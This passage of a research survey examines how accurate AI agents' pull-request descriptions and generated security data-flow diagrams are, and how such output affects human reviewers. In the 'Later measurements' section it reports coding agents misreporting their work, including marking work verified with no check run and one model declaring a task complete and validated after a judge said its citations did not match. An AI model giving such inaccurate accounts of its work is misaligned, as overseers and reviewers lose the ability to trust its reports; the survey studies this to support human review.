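Two other teams used the same collection and reached a more reassuring result. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged agent PRs and 5,081 merged human PRs. Both counts match the numbers of merged PRs in Pham and Ghaleb's data, so the samples almost certainly cover the same dates, December 2024 to July 2025 for the agent PRs and January to June 2025 for the human PRs.

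Ogenrwot and Businge measured similarity in two ways. One was the overlap in words, with extra weight for rare words. Overlap was very low, averaging 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for humans on a scale from 0 to 1, which is unsurprising because descriptions are in English and diffs are mostly code. The other measure used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

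cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and it equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. With one embedding model, CodeBERT, the median was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for humans. With another, GraphCodeBERT, the medians were 0.83 and 0.81. Ogenrwot and Businge concluded that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits, and align with them at least as well as human ones.

Those high scores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. With CodeBERT, the lowest score among all 24,014 agent PRs was 0.72, and half scored between 0.91 and 0.96. The study compares agents with humans, but it doesn't compare descriptions with the diffs of unrelated PRs as a control. If those mismatched pairs scored 0.90, nearly all of the apparent agreement in a score of 0.94 would come from both texts being about software. The study also covers only merged PRs, which excludes 72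 percent of the PRs that Gong and colleagues' rule flagged.

Pham and Ghaleb found that agents write better messages for individual commits than humans do, but worse summaries of whole PRs. They sampled 647 agent PRs and 571 human PRs, and scored each PR description by its similarity to the messages of the commits in that PR. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for humans, a small but statistically significant difference.

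This measure compares the agent's PR description with its own commit messages, without checking either against the code. If the clinic's agent writes "add mobile login limit" in a commit message and repeats it in the PR description, the two match perfectly, even if the code contains no such limit. A human who summarises terse commit messages in different words may score lower even when the summary is correct.

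Pham and Ghaleb scored commit messages against the code only indirectly. They had a second model, CodeT5, write its own message from the changed lines, then measured how closely the real message resembled it. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for humans. GPT-4o also rated the messages, giving agents a median of 4 out of 10 and humans 2. Both methods rely on a model that may misread the change or favour the style of machine-written prose. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

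They also looked for features that predict a "good" description, defined as one with a similarity of 0.9 or more to its commit messages. The best predictor was the length of the commit messages, followed by the length of the PR's title and body. Good descriptions tended to have commit messages of at least 13 words and bodies of at least 80 words. Longer text gives an embedding model more to match, so the similarity measure itself may explain part of this finding. A team that asked its agent for longer descriptions might raise the score but also add more claims for someone to verify.

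### Why resemblance is a poor test of truth

Gong and colleagues tested an embedding method on their own data, using the small model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and it performed badly. It flagged 60.0 percent of all PRs. On the 600 labelled PRs, it had a precision of 0.083, a recall of 0.786 and an F1 of 0.150, which is consistent with flagging about 398 PRs to find 33 of the 42 real mismatches.

The embedding method did only slightly better than guessing. Since 7 percent of the labelled PRs were mismatches, picking 398 at random would find about 28 of the 42. Flagging all 600 would give an F1 of 0.131, close to the embedding method's 0.150. The researchers also tried flagging a PR only when both methods agreed. Precision rose slightly, to 0.760, but recall fell to 0.452, so the combination did worse overall than their simple rule.

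Given this result, high similarity is weak evidence of accuracy until someone has tested the particular measure on descriptions with known errors. CodeBERT might not fail in the same way, because it is a different model and its best threshold may differ, but there are good reasons to expect problems with any measure of this kind.

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, but the truth of a claim can depend on one word or number, and these small differences often matter in a security review. "Limits login attempts to five a minute" and "Removes the limit of five login attempts a minute" have the same subject and most of the same words. Only one can be true of a given diff, but both will have embeddings similar to the diff's. The same problem arises with a limit of five and a limit of fifty, or with "all login routes" and "the website's login route".

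A true statement can also bear little resemblance to the diff. "Fixes a crash on 29 February" may perfectly describe a change from `<` to `<=`, but the two share almost no words. "Support asked for this" matches no line of code because the evidence for it is in the issue. A similarity score gives such sentences low marks and rewards a description that just repeats function names from the diff.

Omissions also have little effect on the similarity score. If 600 changed lines concern a new booking page and one concerns permissions, a summary that describes only the booking page will closely resemble the diff as a whole. The permissions line contributes very little to the diff's vector, however much it matters to the clinic's patients.

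To test whether a summary is true, a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues judge review comments this way and reject any claim that the diff supports only in part. By that standard, "adds a limit to all login routes" fails when the diff covers only one of two routes, although its similarity score would be excellent. True claims also fail this standard when their evidence lies outside the diff, such as in a test result, so a reviewer would need to check claims against the test log and the issue as well.

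### What developers changed in 2023

An earlier study by Xiao and colleagues looked instead at what people did to the generated text. It covered 18,256 PRs from 22 March to 31 August 2023, when GitHub was testing "Copilot for Pull Requests" with a limited group of projects. A developer typed a marker into the description, and GPT-4 replaced it with a summary, a detailed walkthrough of the changes or a poem. Both the model and the product have since changed, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

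Using GitHub's edit history for PR descriptions, the researchers found that developers had edited the generated text by hand in 311 of 17,177 merged or closed PRs, or 1.8 percent. The researchers excluded PRs in which developers ran the tool again, so the real share may be higher. The low rate may mean that the summaries were mostly right, or that few people read them closely enough to object.

The researchers identified 414 actions in the edits, 24 of which were false alarms. Developers deleted part of the generated text in 95 cases, refined the wording in 86, dropped a whole section in 72 and replaced the text with their own in 61. In 51 cases they rearranged the generated text or swapped one type of generated content for another. Only 25 actions added changes or context that the tool had left out.

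Many of the edits were unrelated to accuracy. Nearly half of the dropped sections were poems, and some developers removed the links to the diff, apparently for appearance. Other edits corrected mistakes. One developer changed the name of a setting from `BASIC_METADATA_OVERRIDE_KEYS` to `BASIC_METADATA_KEYS`. Another replaced "unused methods" with "duplicate method definitions", which gives a different reason for deleting the code. A third developer struck out the whole summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time".

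One sentence that a developer deleted made a claim about behaviour. The PR reduced the number of routine messages that part of a self-driving system wrote to its log, and the summary said this improved the "readability and performance" of the program that plans lane changes. Fewer log messages might make a program slightly faster, but such a diff doesn't prove it. Gong and colleagues' rule would not have flagged the sentence.

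In the text that developers wrote alongside the summaries, links to issues and other documents made up 22.7 percent of the additions, statements of the PR's purpose 12.8 percent, and information about testing 9.2 percent. These are largely claims about intent and checks that a tool working from the diff alone cannot support. Logs from test runs appeared in only four cases (0.7 percent).

Projects merged 84 percent of the PRs with Copilot text, compared with 71 percent of 54,188 other PRs from the same period. After adjusting for differences such as the size of the change and the author's experience, Xiao and colleagues estimated that Copilot text raised the odds of a merge by a factor of 1.57 and cut review time by 19.3 hours. The factor of 1.57 applies to odds, not probability, and the raw merge rate was only about 1.2 times as high. The teams that used the tool were early adopters who chose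 when to use it. Neither result shows that the summaries were accurate, because trusting an inaccurate summary can also lead a reviewer to approve a PR faster.

GitHub still warns that its current summary tool may "hallucinate" false statements, and it requires users to review the summaries. Its documentation gives no error rate.

### Later measurements

Four papers from October 2026 study agents closer to current ones, but they mostly cover claims that the work is finished or tested. They provide indirect evidence about PR descriptions.

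*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which has the largest sample, examined whether, when coding agents marked their own work as verified, a relevant check had run after the last code change. Over complete runs, there was no such check behind the mark in 22 of 510 cases (4.3 percent) in one version of the experiment and 32 of 510 (6.3 percent) in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI assistant with access to the overall results reviewed the records, so its labels are weaker evidence than independent human judgements.

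*AgentSWE* (2026) compares the final reports of agents, whose task was to build or improve other agents, with the records of their work. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed that the job was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, a Qwen3.6 model reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved, one round after a judge had told it that there were no matching citations. In this small set, at least, admissions of failure were more reliable than claims of success.

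The smallest study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), tested ten claims of code fixes made by agents in a live system. A mechanical check looked for the code each claim named and the place that calls it. Four claims failed, most often because they gave the wrong location. With only ten cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

*VeeReview* (2026) covers agent-authored PRs. Its tool, also called VeeReview, looks for evidence that each part of a change comes with a matching check, such as a test. An audit of the tool's output found 77 statements that a PR had added no test, and 21 of them (27 percent) conflicted with the diff, which contained a test file. These statements seem to be the tool's own explanations, so the 27 percent is an error rate for a reviewer-side tool, not for the agents' descriptions. The error is still striking because the list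 of changed files is enough to reveal it. The audit also found that 56 of 147 references to automated checks appeared next to checks that had passed, but it did not establish whether those references misstated the result.

None of the four repeats Gong and colleagues' comparison of whole descriptions with diffs, so they cannot show whether phantom changes and omissions have become rarer since July 2025.

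## Judging whether a security diagram matches the system

Measuring the accuracy of a security diagram requires knowing what the system contains. A limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no study that measures the accuracy of diagrams drawn by AI agents for security review. Researchers have scored diagrams that conventional programs extract from code, and diagrams that language models draw from written requirements or, for purposes other than security review, from code.

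### Building the ground truth

Schneider and Scandariato (2023), in *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, tested Code2DFD, a program that extracts data-flow diagrams from code. They found no suitable public collection of diagrams to test it against, so they used one they had built by hand from 17 open-source Java applications. Each application consists of microservices, small programs that run separately and exchange data over a network. One researcher drew the diagrams from the code and three others checked them. The dataset gives the file and lines of code that prove the diagrams' elements exist.

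The same approach works for other systems. The sources listed here for processes, data stores, external entities and flows are mostly those Schneider and Scandariato used.

| Element | Where to find the evidence | In the clinic's system |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Build files and deployment files | A deployment file starts `booking-service` |
| Data store | Deployment files and connection settings | The same file starts `appointments-db` |
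| External entity | Calls to something that no deployment file starts | The address of a text-message company |
| Data flow | Calls between services, database connections, message queues | The booking service saves an appointment |
| Trust boundary | Network and access settings, and people who know who controls each part | The contract with a storage company |
| Security label | Login, permission and encryption settings in code and configuration | A setting that turns on encryption |

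To check a trust boundary, someone at the clinic may have to confirm who controls a machine, since the code often doesn't show it. Schneider and Scandariato scored security labels but had no category for trust boundaries.

The scorer needs a rule for which way arrows point before counting anything. Schneider and Scandariato draw arrows from the component that provides the data to the one that uses it. When the booking service queries the database for free times, the arrow runs from the database to the service, even though the service sends the request. Someone who draws arrows from the caller to the component it calls would reverse this one, and the two diagrams would seem to contradict each other.

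Scoring also needs a rule for differences in the level of detail. Suppose the clinic's ground truth has separate boxes for the reporting job and the backup job, but the generated diagram has one box for both. The scorer can count the lost detail as omissions or merge the two boxes in the ground truth. Merging raises the score but can hide a flow that matters for security, so keeping the detailed version is safer wherever data leaves the system.

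The ground truth also has to cover the same system as the diagram. Development teams often keep each microservice in its own repository. *ModARO* (Manglaras, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single codebase then gives a full view of the system. If the clinic's reminder service is in another repository, an agent that reads only the booking repository may leave out the text-message company that receives phone numbers. That omission counts against a diagram titled "Clinic system", but not against one titled "Booking repository only".

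### Matching and counting

The scorer matches components first, because a flow can be correct only if the components at both ends are correct. The scorer also has to judge when two names refer to the same component, as "Appointments DB" and `appointments-db` do. Code2DFD twice drew one database as two boxes because the application used two names for it, and Schneider and Scandariato counted the extra box as an error.

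A flow matches if it joins the same two components in the same direction. A backwards arrow therefore counts as two errors, because the diagram includes a flow that doesn't exist and omits one that does. For each matched flow, the scorer then checks whether the diagram puts the two ends on the correct sides of the trust boundary. It checks security labels last, counting each one only if it is on the right element. For each group of elements, the scorer then separately calculates precision, which falls when the diagram invents elements, and recall, which falls when it omits them.

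Suppose the clinic's system has ten real flows, four of which cross a trust boundary.

| Flow | Data | Crosses a boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to booking service | Name and preferred time | Yes |
| Booking service to browser | Confirmation | Yes |
| Booking service to appointments database | New appointment | No |
| Appointments database to booking service | Free times | No |
| Appointments database to reporting job | Past appointments | No |
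| Reporting job to reports store | Monthly totals | No |
| Appointments database to backup job | All patient records | No |
| Backup job to storage company | All patient records | Yes |
| Booking service to reminder service | Phone number and time | No |
| Reminder service to text-message company | Phone number and message | Yes |

A generated diagram shows nine of these flows correctly. It omits the one from the backup job to the storage company and invents one from the reporting job to the booking service. Its overall precision and recall are both 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. But recall is 6 out of 6 for internal flows and only 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, for those that cross a boundary, and the missing flow carries every patient's records to another company.

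Different mistakes can produce the same overall score. If the diagram drew the storage arrow backwards but showed the other nine flows correctly and added no others, precision and recall would again both be 90 percent. If it drew all ten flows correctly but placed the storage company inside the clinic's trust boundary, both scores would be 100 percent, even though the diagram would show only three of the four boundary crossings. A useful score therefore includes separate counts for components, flows, boundary crossings and labels, along with a list of the errors, which is usually short.

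### What conventional programs can extract

Code2DFD reads deployment and configuration files to find the services, then searches the code for telltale commands. For example, a Java line that begins `@FeignClient(name = "account-service")` shows that one service calls another. Where developers have chosen their own names, the program searches again for each new name it finds. It uses no language model, and a run takes about four seconds on average.

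Schneider and Scandariato used seven of the 17 applications while developing the program and kept the other ten for testing it. The table gives the results for those ten.

| Element | Correct | Invented | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services, including databases | 70 | 1 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| External entities | 18 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Flows | 152 | 7 | 29 | 96% | 84% |
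| All labels | 596 | 53 | 120 | 92% | 83% |
| Security labels only | | | | 88% | 75% |

The program found every service but missed about a sixth of the flows and a quarter of the security labels. A service usually has an entry in one file, while the evidence for a flow may be split between the sender's code, the receiver's code and a settings file. Login and permission controls were especially hard to detect because they need detailed configuration in many places. In one diagram, the program missed 11 of the 29 flows, a much higher share than average.

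Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, later ran nine extraction programs on the same 17 applications. All nine examine the code without running it (static analysis). Eight are meant to find connections between components. The number of real connections each program could have found differs because some programs could not analyse every application.

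| Program | Real connections | Found | Invented | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 385 | 320 | 27 | 92% | 83% |
| MicroDepGraph | 245 | 124 | 2 | 98% | 51% |
| Attack Graph Generator | 324 | 279 | 432 | 39% | 86% |
| RAD-source | 385 | 7 | 2 | 78% | 2% |
| Prophet | 385 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 1% |
| RAD | 259 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| ContextMap | 206 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| MicroGraal | 173 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

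Almost all the connections MicroDepGraph drew were real, but it missed about half of those in the system. Attack Graph Generator found more of the real connections, but most of the ones it drew were false. RAD, ContextMap and MicroGraal found none, although the researchers confirmed that the programs had run correctly. So when a tool runs successfully and finds no connections, that isn't evidence that the system has none.

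Combining programs helped a little. Across components, connections and the addresses at which services accept requests, the best combination of four reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for Code2DFD alone. The comparison is not fully independent, because both of Code2DFD's creators took part in it and had used seven of the applications to develop the program. But Code2DFD did about as well on the other ten, so this probably doesn't explain its lead.

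All 17 applications are Java systems with between five and 17 components, and most companies' systems are larger and more varied. The percentages are also not error rates for AI-drawn diagrams, because the programs' errors have different causes from a language model's. Code2DFD misses a flow when nobody has written a rule for the technology involved. A language model might recognise unfamiliar code, but it might also draw a gateway that isn't there because similar systems usually have one. The evidence for a flow is still scattered across files, though, so arrows are probably harder than boxes for models too.

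### Diagrams drawn from written requirements

*Automating Data Flow Diagram Generation from User Stories Using Large Language Models* (Herwanto, 2024) tested four models on 17 software projects. Herwanto gave each model five user stories per project and asked for a data-flow diagram. User stories are short statements of what someone wants from a system, such as "As a patient, I want to book an appointment online". There were no reference diagrams, so three software-engineering instructors rated the results from 1 to 5 for completeness and correctness. The instructors rated five projects together and split the other 12 with Herwanto.

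| Model | Median completeness, 17 projects | Median correctness, 17 projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Herwanto found that the instructors agreed moderately well on how to rank the four models, with an average correlation of 0.62. Agreeing on a ranking is easier than agreeing on whether a particular arrow is right.

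The raters also noticed that the diagrams nearly always showed data flowing from external entities to processes and from processes to data stores, and rarely back. Herwanto attributes this to the example in his prompt, in which every flow ran one way. In the clinic's diagram, the same fault would leave out the arrows for the confirmation sent to the browser and the records leaving the database, which would interest a security engineer most when looking for data leaks.

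*LLM-based Privacy Specification and Data Flow Diagram Derivation for Privacy Analysis* (Gehrig, 2026), a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared diagrams drawn by a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with diagrams drawn by 20 people. The model started from written requirements. It cleaned them up, identified the elements and then connected them, while automatic checks enforced the format. Twelve raters scored both kinds of diagram without knowing their origin.

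On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's diagrams averaged 2.5 for completeness and 2.9 for correctness, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 for the human diagrams. Raters most often flagged missing elements and hallucinations in the model's diagrams. One of its four diagrams was about as good as the average human one. The format checks kept the diagrams well formed but did not ensure their content was correct.

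Gehrig treats these ratings as only directional because there were just four model-drawn diagrams and agreement between raters fell below the usual reliability threshold on both measures. He suggests that tasks with several valid solutions are hard to score consistently. The human diagrams averaged only 3.6 for correctness, so a human-made diagram is not a safe ground truth until other people have checked it.

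The two studies used different raters, requirements and formats, and Herwanto's study had no human diagrams for comparison, so GPT-4 Turbo's 4.0 in 2024 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.9 in 2026 do not show that newer models draw worse diagrams. Raters in both studies compared each diagram with a written description, so a diagram without the storage company could get full marks if the clinic's requirements never mention backups.

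### Diagrams drawn from code

Much of the research on model-drawn diagrams concerns class diagrams, which show the building blocks of a program's code and how they relate, but not where data goes or who can reach it. *Using LLMs to extract UML class diagrams from Java and Python programs* (Siala and Lano, 2025) tested five small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 14 Java and 16 Python programs. Conventional parsers produced the reference diagrams, which is possible because the code states the classes and many of their relationships explicitly. The researchers compared the models' diagrams with the references by hand because the models' output formats varied too much for an automatic comparison.

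All five models did better on Python than on Java, and the DeepSeek and Mistral models did best overall. The two weakest models had a precision of around 60 percent on the Java programs. In one typical error, StarCoder2 identified two classes correctly but recorded that one used the other instead of containing it. The selected programs were easy cases because each had only one to six classes.

The published scores may also be better than a user would get from a single attempt. Siala and Lano ran a model up to five times and kept the most accurate diagram. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) reports that identical prompts may produce different diagrams, and its researchers kept the best of three. A reviewer usually sees one diagram and has no reference to compare it with. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of the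 field, lists the recurring faults as invented elements, wrong relationships and incomplete diagrams, particularly in complex tasks.

*LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers had models draw architecture diagrams, which show a system's main parts and connections, for 340 open-source repositories, and used each project's published diagram as the ground truth. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 with three prompt styles. They also tested two agents, Claude Code (a general coding agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and ArchView (which they built for this task). In each of the 13 set-ups, 88 to 96 percent of the diagrams compiled into a picture.

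Accuracy was much lower. Two of the researchers rated diagrams for 22 repositories without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows the share of accuracy ratings at each level.

| Method | Fully accurate | Partly accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchView (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V2.5, one example in the prompt | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no example | 5% | 47% | 47% |
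| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten examples | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Code (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0% | 9% | 91% |

Claude Code's diagrams had too many components and showed the details of the code rather than the system's main parts. An automatic measure of visual similarity barely reflected this problem, with Claude Code scoring 0.55 and ArchView 0.60 on a scale where 1 means identical pictures. Like the embedding scores for PR descriptions, the measure mostly captures resemblance.

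The study is a poor guide to current agents. The models are old, and every method worked from a summary of the repository written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, so an agent that reads the code itself might do much better. The reference diagrams may also be outdated. Sathvika and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found that projects never update 75 percent of such diagrams, so a drawing that correctly shows the current code may lose marks for differing from the reference. A drawing also loses marks for detail that the published diagram lacks, even though a security engineer might want that detail. Only about 2 percent of the reference diagrams dealt with security.

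### Finding security controls in code

A security diagram may also mark a control as present, with a label such as "checks password" or "limits requests". *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models can find such controls in code. A security pattern is a standard solution to a common security problem, described as a set of roles and the interactions between them. In the pattern for password login, for instance, one part blocks users who have not logged in, another stores the password data, and a third compares the submitted password with the stored one. The models had to classify each role as present in the repository, supplied by an outside library, or missing.

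The test covered 100 cases from 93 Java and Python repositories, and five patterns: password login, two kinds of access token, session-based access control and rate limiting. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4.0 Flash and GLM-5.3. They could search and read the code, and a conventional analysis program then traced the calls between the parts they found. Claude Code drafted the reference answers, and two senior engineers approved or corrected them. This saves work, but engineers may accept mistakes in a plausible draft.

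On average, the models gave the correct status for 84 percent of the roles in a case. Going by the published counts, answering "present" every time would have scored about 70 percent. Here too, the models were better at finding the parts than the connections between them, scoring 0.84 for locating each role in the code and 0.66 for interactions, on scales from 0 to 1.

Errors about missing roles matter most for security. GPT-6.1 Sol reported 18 percent of missing roles as present or supplied by a library, and the other three models did so for 30 to 34 percent. If no part of the clinic's login enforced the limit on attempts, such an error could add a "limits requests" label to the diagram and lead the security engineer to rule out password guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol's caution also led it to report 48 percent of the roles supplied by libraries as missing. That error wastes time, but it is less likely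 to leave an attack unexamined.

Static analysis misses some controls because the code never calls them directly. In Spring, a widely used Java framework, a developer can write the marker `@PreAuthorize` above a function, and the framework checks the user's permission when the program runs. No line of code connects the login check to the permission check. Interaction scores for session-based access control in Java, where this was common, were only 0.16 to 0.46.

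Three of the four models scored higher on those Java cases when they read the whole repository at once and answered without the analysis program. Nguyen and colleagues do not count this as better recovery, because the models had supplied the order of events from their general knowledge of Spring. A diagram drawn this way could contain an arrow that is correct but unsupported. Relying on the same general knowledge would produce a false arrow in a project that had configured Spring differently.

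In the 80 runs where a model located every role exactly, the analysis program recovered the interactions perfectly 73 times. This is weaker evidence for leaving the tracing to a conventional program than it looks, because the researchers used the same tracing rules to draft the ground-truth interactions, which the engineers then checked.

### How far the indirect evidence carries

Threat-modelling research has mostly evaluated the threats a method finds, and has often taken the diagram as a correct input. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have typically validated a method by comparing its results with those of people. For *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), a study of banking systems, the researchers made 50 samples by hand in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool and verified them. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes agents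 that start from a code repository, but they produce attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, rather than data-flow diagrams. A list of threats can score well even if the agent misunderstood part of the system, because many threats apply to almost any web application.

The indirect studies agree that a diagram can display properly and still be badly wrong, that omissions are common whether the input is code or text, and that connections are harder to recover than components. The output of recent models also still sometimes includes controls that don't exist. Reviewers have good reason to expect these faults in a generated security diagram and to look for them first.

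None of the studies gives an error rate for the diagrams that security engineers now receive. The studies with the clearest ground truth used conventional programs or small class diagrams, and the largest test of whole-system diagrams used old models and unreliable references. Nguyen and colleagues tested recent models on real code, but they gave each model a list of roles to look for. An agent that draws a diagram from scratch has to decide what to include, which is probably harder. None of the scores covers trust boundaries separately, so there is no measured basis for trusting the dashed lines that mark them in a generated diagram.

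An imperfect diagram may still be better than none. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a site about threat modelling, argues that accuracy and completeness are concerns, but that a language model might help when the alternative is no threat model or one made by untrained people. This argument is most convincing when engineers treat the diagram as a list of things to check. It fails if they use the diagram to rule threats out, because a missing arrow can then lead them to skip a threat they might have investigated without the diagram.

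### What a correct diagram leaves out

Even a diagram with perfect precision and recall may lack information a security engineer needs. Schneider and Scandariato report Sion and colleagues' criticism that the four basic elements cannot express enough about security. In the clinic's diagram, the arrow from the browser to the booking service looks the same whether or not the service checks the patient's identity, and the arrow to the storage company looks the same whether or not the records are encrypted.

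The usual response is to add the missing information to the diagram. Some methods add trust boundaries, and Schneider and Scandariato add labels. One label might mark a service as the login server, and another might indicate that a flow carries a password in readable form. In their example from PiggyMetrics, a personal-finance application, the label on an outside mail server shows that its username and password are in plain text in the code, while the basic diagram would show only that the application uses a mail server.

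Labels solve part of the problem, but they can also be wrong. Code2DFD missed a quarter of the security labels, so a missing "encrypted" label is as ambiguous as a missing arrow. To remove that ambiguity, a diagram would need explicit labels for "checked and absent" and "not checked". When Code2DFD found a circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops calls to a failing service, it marked every outgoing flow from that service as protected, which was not always true. Other labels described old code that no longer had any effect.

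Labels also make a diagram harder to read. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes the basic notation as simple and easy to learn, but labels add a lot to it. Schneider and Scandariato made diagrams by hand that average about 84 labels each, compared with about 33 boxes and arrows, and left some labels out of their printed example to keep it readable. A team could keep the labels in a linked table, or show only those on boundary-crossing flows. Experiments such as *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024) test whether diagrams improve an analyst's work at all.

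More labels cannot settle every question, because most labels record only that a mechanism exists. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that finding the individual mechanisms in a security pattern does not establish how they work together. The clinic's diagram could correctly label the browser's arrow "login required" and the database's arrow "encrypted" and still not show that a logged-in patient can change the number in the page's address and read someone else's appointment.

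## How generated explanations affect the people who review

A false sentence in a PR description does little harm if the reviewer reads the diff and notices the mistake. The harm comes from over-reliance, which means accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate warrants. Evidence on how people use AI output comes from experiments, surveys and records of past GitHub reviews. Most of the experiments cover related tasks, such as reviewing code with the help of AI comments, so they are indirect evidence about summaries and diagrams.

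### Security analysts with a diagram

*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* reports an experiment in which 24 people answered security questions about microservice applications. Each participant worked once from the source code alone and once from the code plus a data-flow diagram and links to evidence in the code. Participants' scores for correct answers were 41 percent higher with the diagram. They also had to support their answers with evidence, and those who said they had used the links scored about four times as high for that evidence.

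The 41 percent gain is good evidence that a diagram with links helps, because the researchers compared the same people with and without one. The evidence for the links themselves is weaker, because participants chose whether to use them and the more careful ones may have been more likely to. The experiment also did not test what happens when the diagram is wrong. If the clinic's diagram omitted the flow from the backup job to the storage company, an analyst who relied on it could answer quickly and confidently that backups stay inside the clinic.

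*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* tests advice from a language model as well as diagrams. It is a registered report, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the main data. The main study is for practitioners, but the report includes a pilot with 41 master's students. The students read about updating a code repository on GitHub and starting a program on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. For each task, they selected the threats they thought were real from five real and five bogus ones. The researchers randomly gave them a data-flow diagram, access to ChatGPT-3.5, both or neither.

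| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and AI advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column shows the number of correct judgements, which are real threats accepted plus bogus threats rejected. The advice mainly made students accept more threats, both real and bogus. Students with advice alone accepted 2.0 more real threats and 1.6 more bogus ones than students with no help, so they made about the same number of correct judgements. Students with both kinds of help did worst, with 10.7 correct judgements, barely more than the 10 expected from guessing.

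All 21 students with access to the model took the first advice it gave. Ten of them agreed that it was useful for the GitHub task and 14 for the Kubernetes task.

A security team might still want such advice, because rejecting a real threat can leave an attack unexamined, while accepting a bogus one wastes time. Students with advice alone missed 0.6 of the ten real threats, while students with no help missed 2.6.

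The pilot is too small to settle any of this, with about ten students in each group. Of the 21 students who had AI advice, 19 were new to security or had only attended some lectures. The model is also several generations old. Some of the "bogus" threats are debatable. In one, an outsider submits code to the GitHub repository, and the researchers call it bogus because GitHub lets owners protect their branches. That defence works only if the owner has switched it on, so a student could reasonably have accepted the threat.

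The diagram helped the 24 participants in the other experiment but not the students, probably because the tasks differed. A diagram saves a lot of searching when someone must answer questions about an unfamiliar code base. The students were judging general threats to well-known platforms from a written description, and their diagram had no links to code that they could check.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's findings

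Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether a generated review helps people find problems in code. They recorded more than 50 hours of reviews by 29 experts, some done with a generated review and some without. Experts who had the generated review judged most of its issues to be valid. They concentrated on the places it pointed to and searched the rest of the code less. They found more low-severity issues than experts who reviewed entirely by hand, but no more high-severity ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident.

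A generated summary may direct attention in the same way. If the summary of the clinic's PR describes a new limit on login attempts, the reviewer will probably open the login files first and may never look closely at a one-line change to the permission check. This is an inference from review comments, which point to a particular line, whereas a summary usually describes the whole change.

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, came closer to testing the summary itself. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two PRs from the company's own code. For one PR, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini showed them a summary and a list of possible problems before they started. For the other, it gave no summary and waited for questions. The researchers varied which PR got the summary. They included the question-only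 version partly because work by Tufano and colleagues suggested that highlighted lines can make reviewers overlook other areas of the code.

The developers generally preferred to see the summary first, especially for large PRs and unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask questions as needed when they knew the code well. The assistant could search the diff, the rest of the code and the written requirements, and one reviewer said its summary included something he would have missed. It also made mistakes, such as wrongly reporting a missing import. Reviewers had trouble telling important findings from minor ones in long summaries.

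Several developers described how over-reliance might begin. One expected to get "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions and miss something else. Another would let the AI do most of the reviewing on small, low-risk changes. A third thought the tool would most affect colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. It might improve their reviews, or it might make skimming easier to justify.

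Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not count how many defects the developers found, so the results show what the developers liked, not whether they reviewed better. The researchers also built the assistant themselves and recruited volunteers from inside the company. None of the experiments described here gave one group a true PR summary and another a false one, so none directly measures how often a false summary leads someone to approve a bad change.

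### AI labels and complicated code

Labeling code as AI-written might make reviewers more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on this question, which had mixed results.

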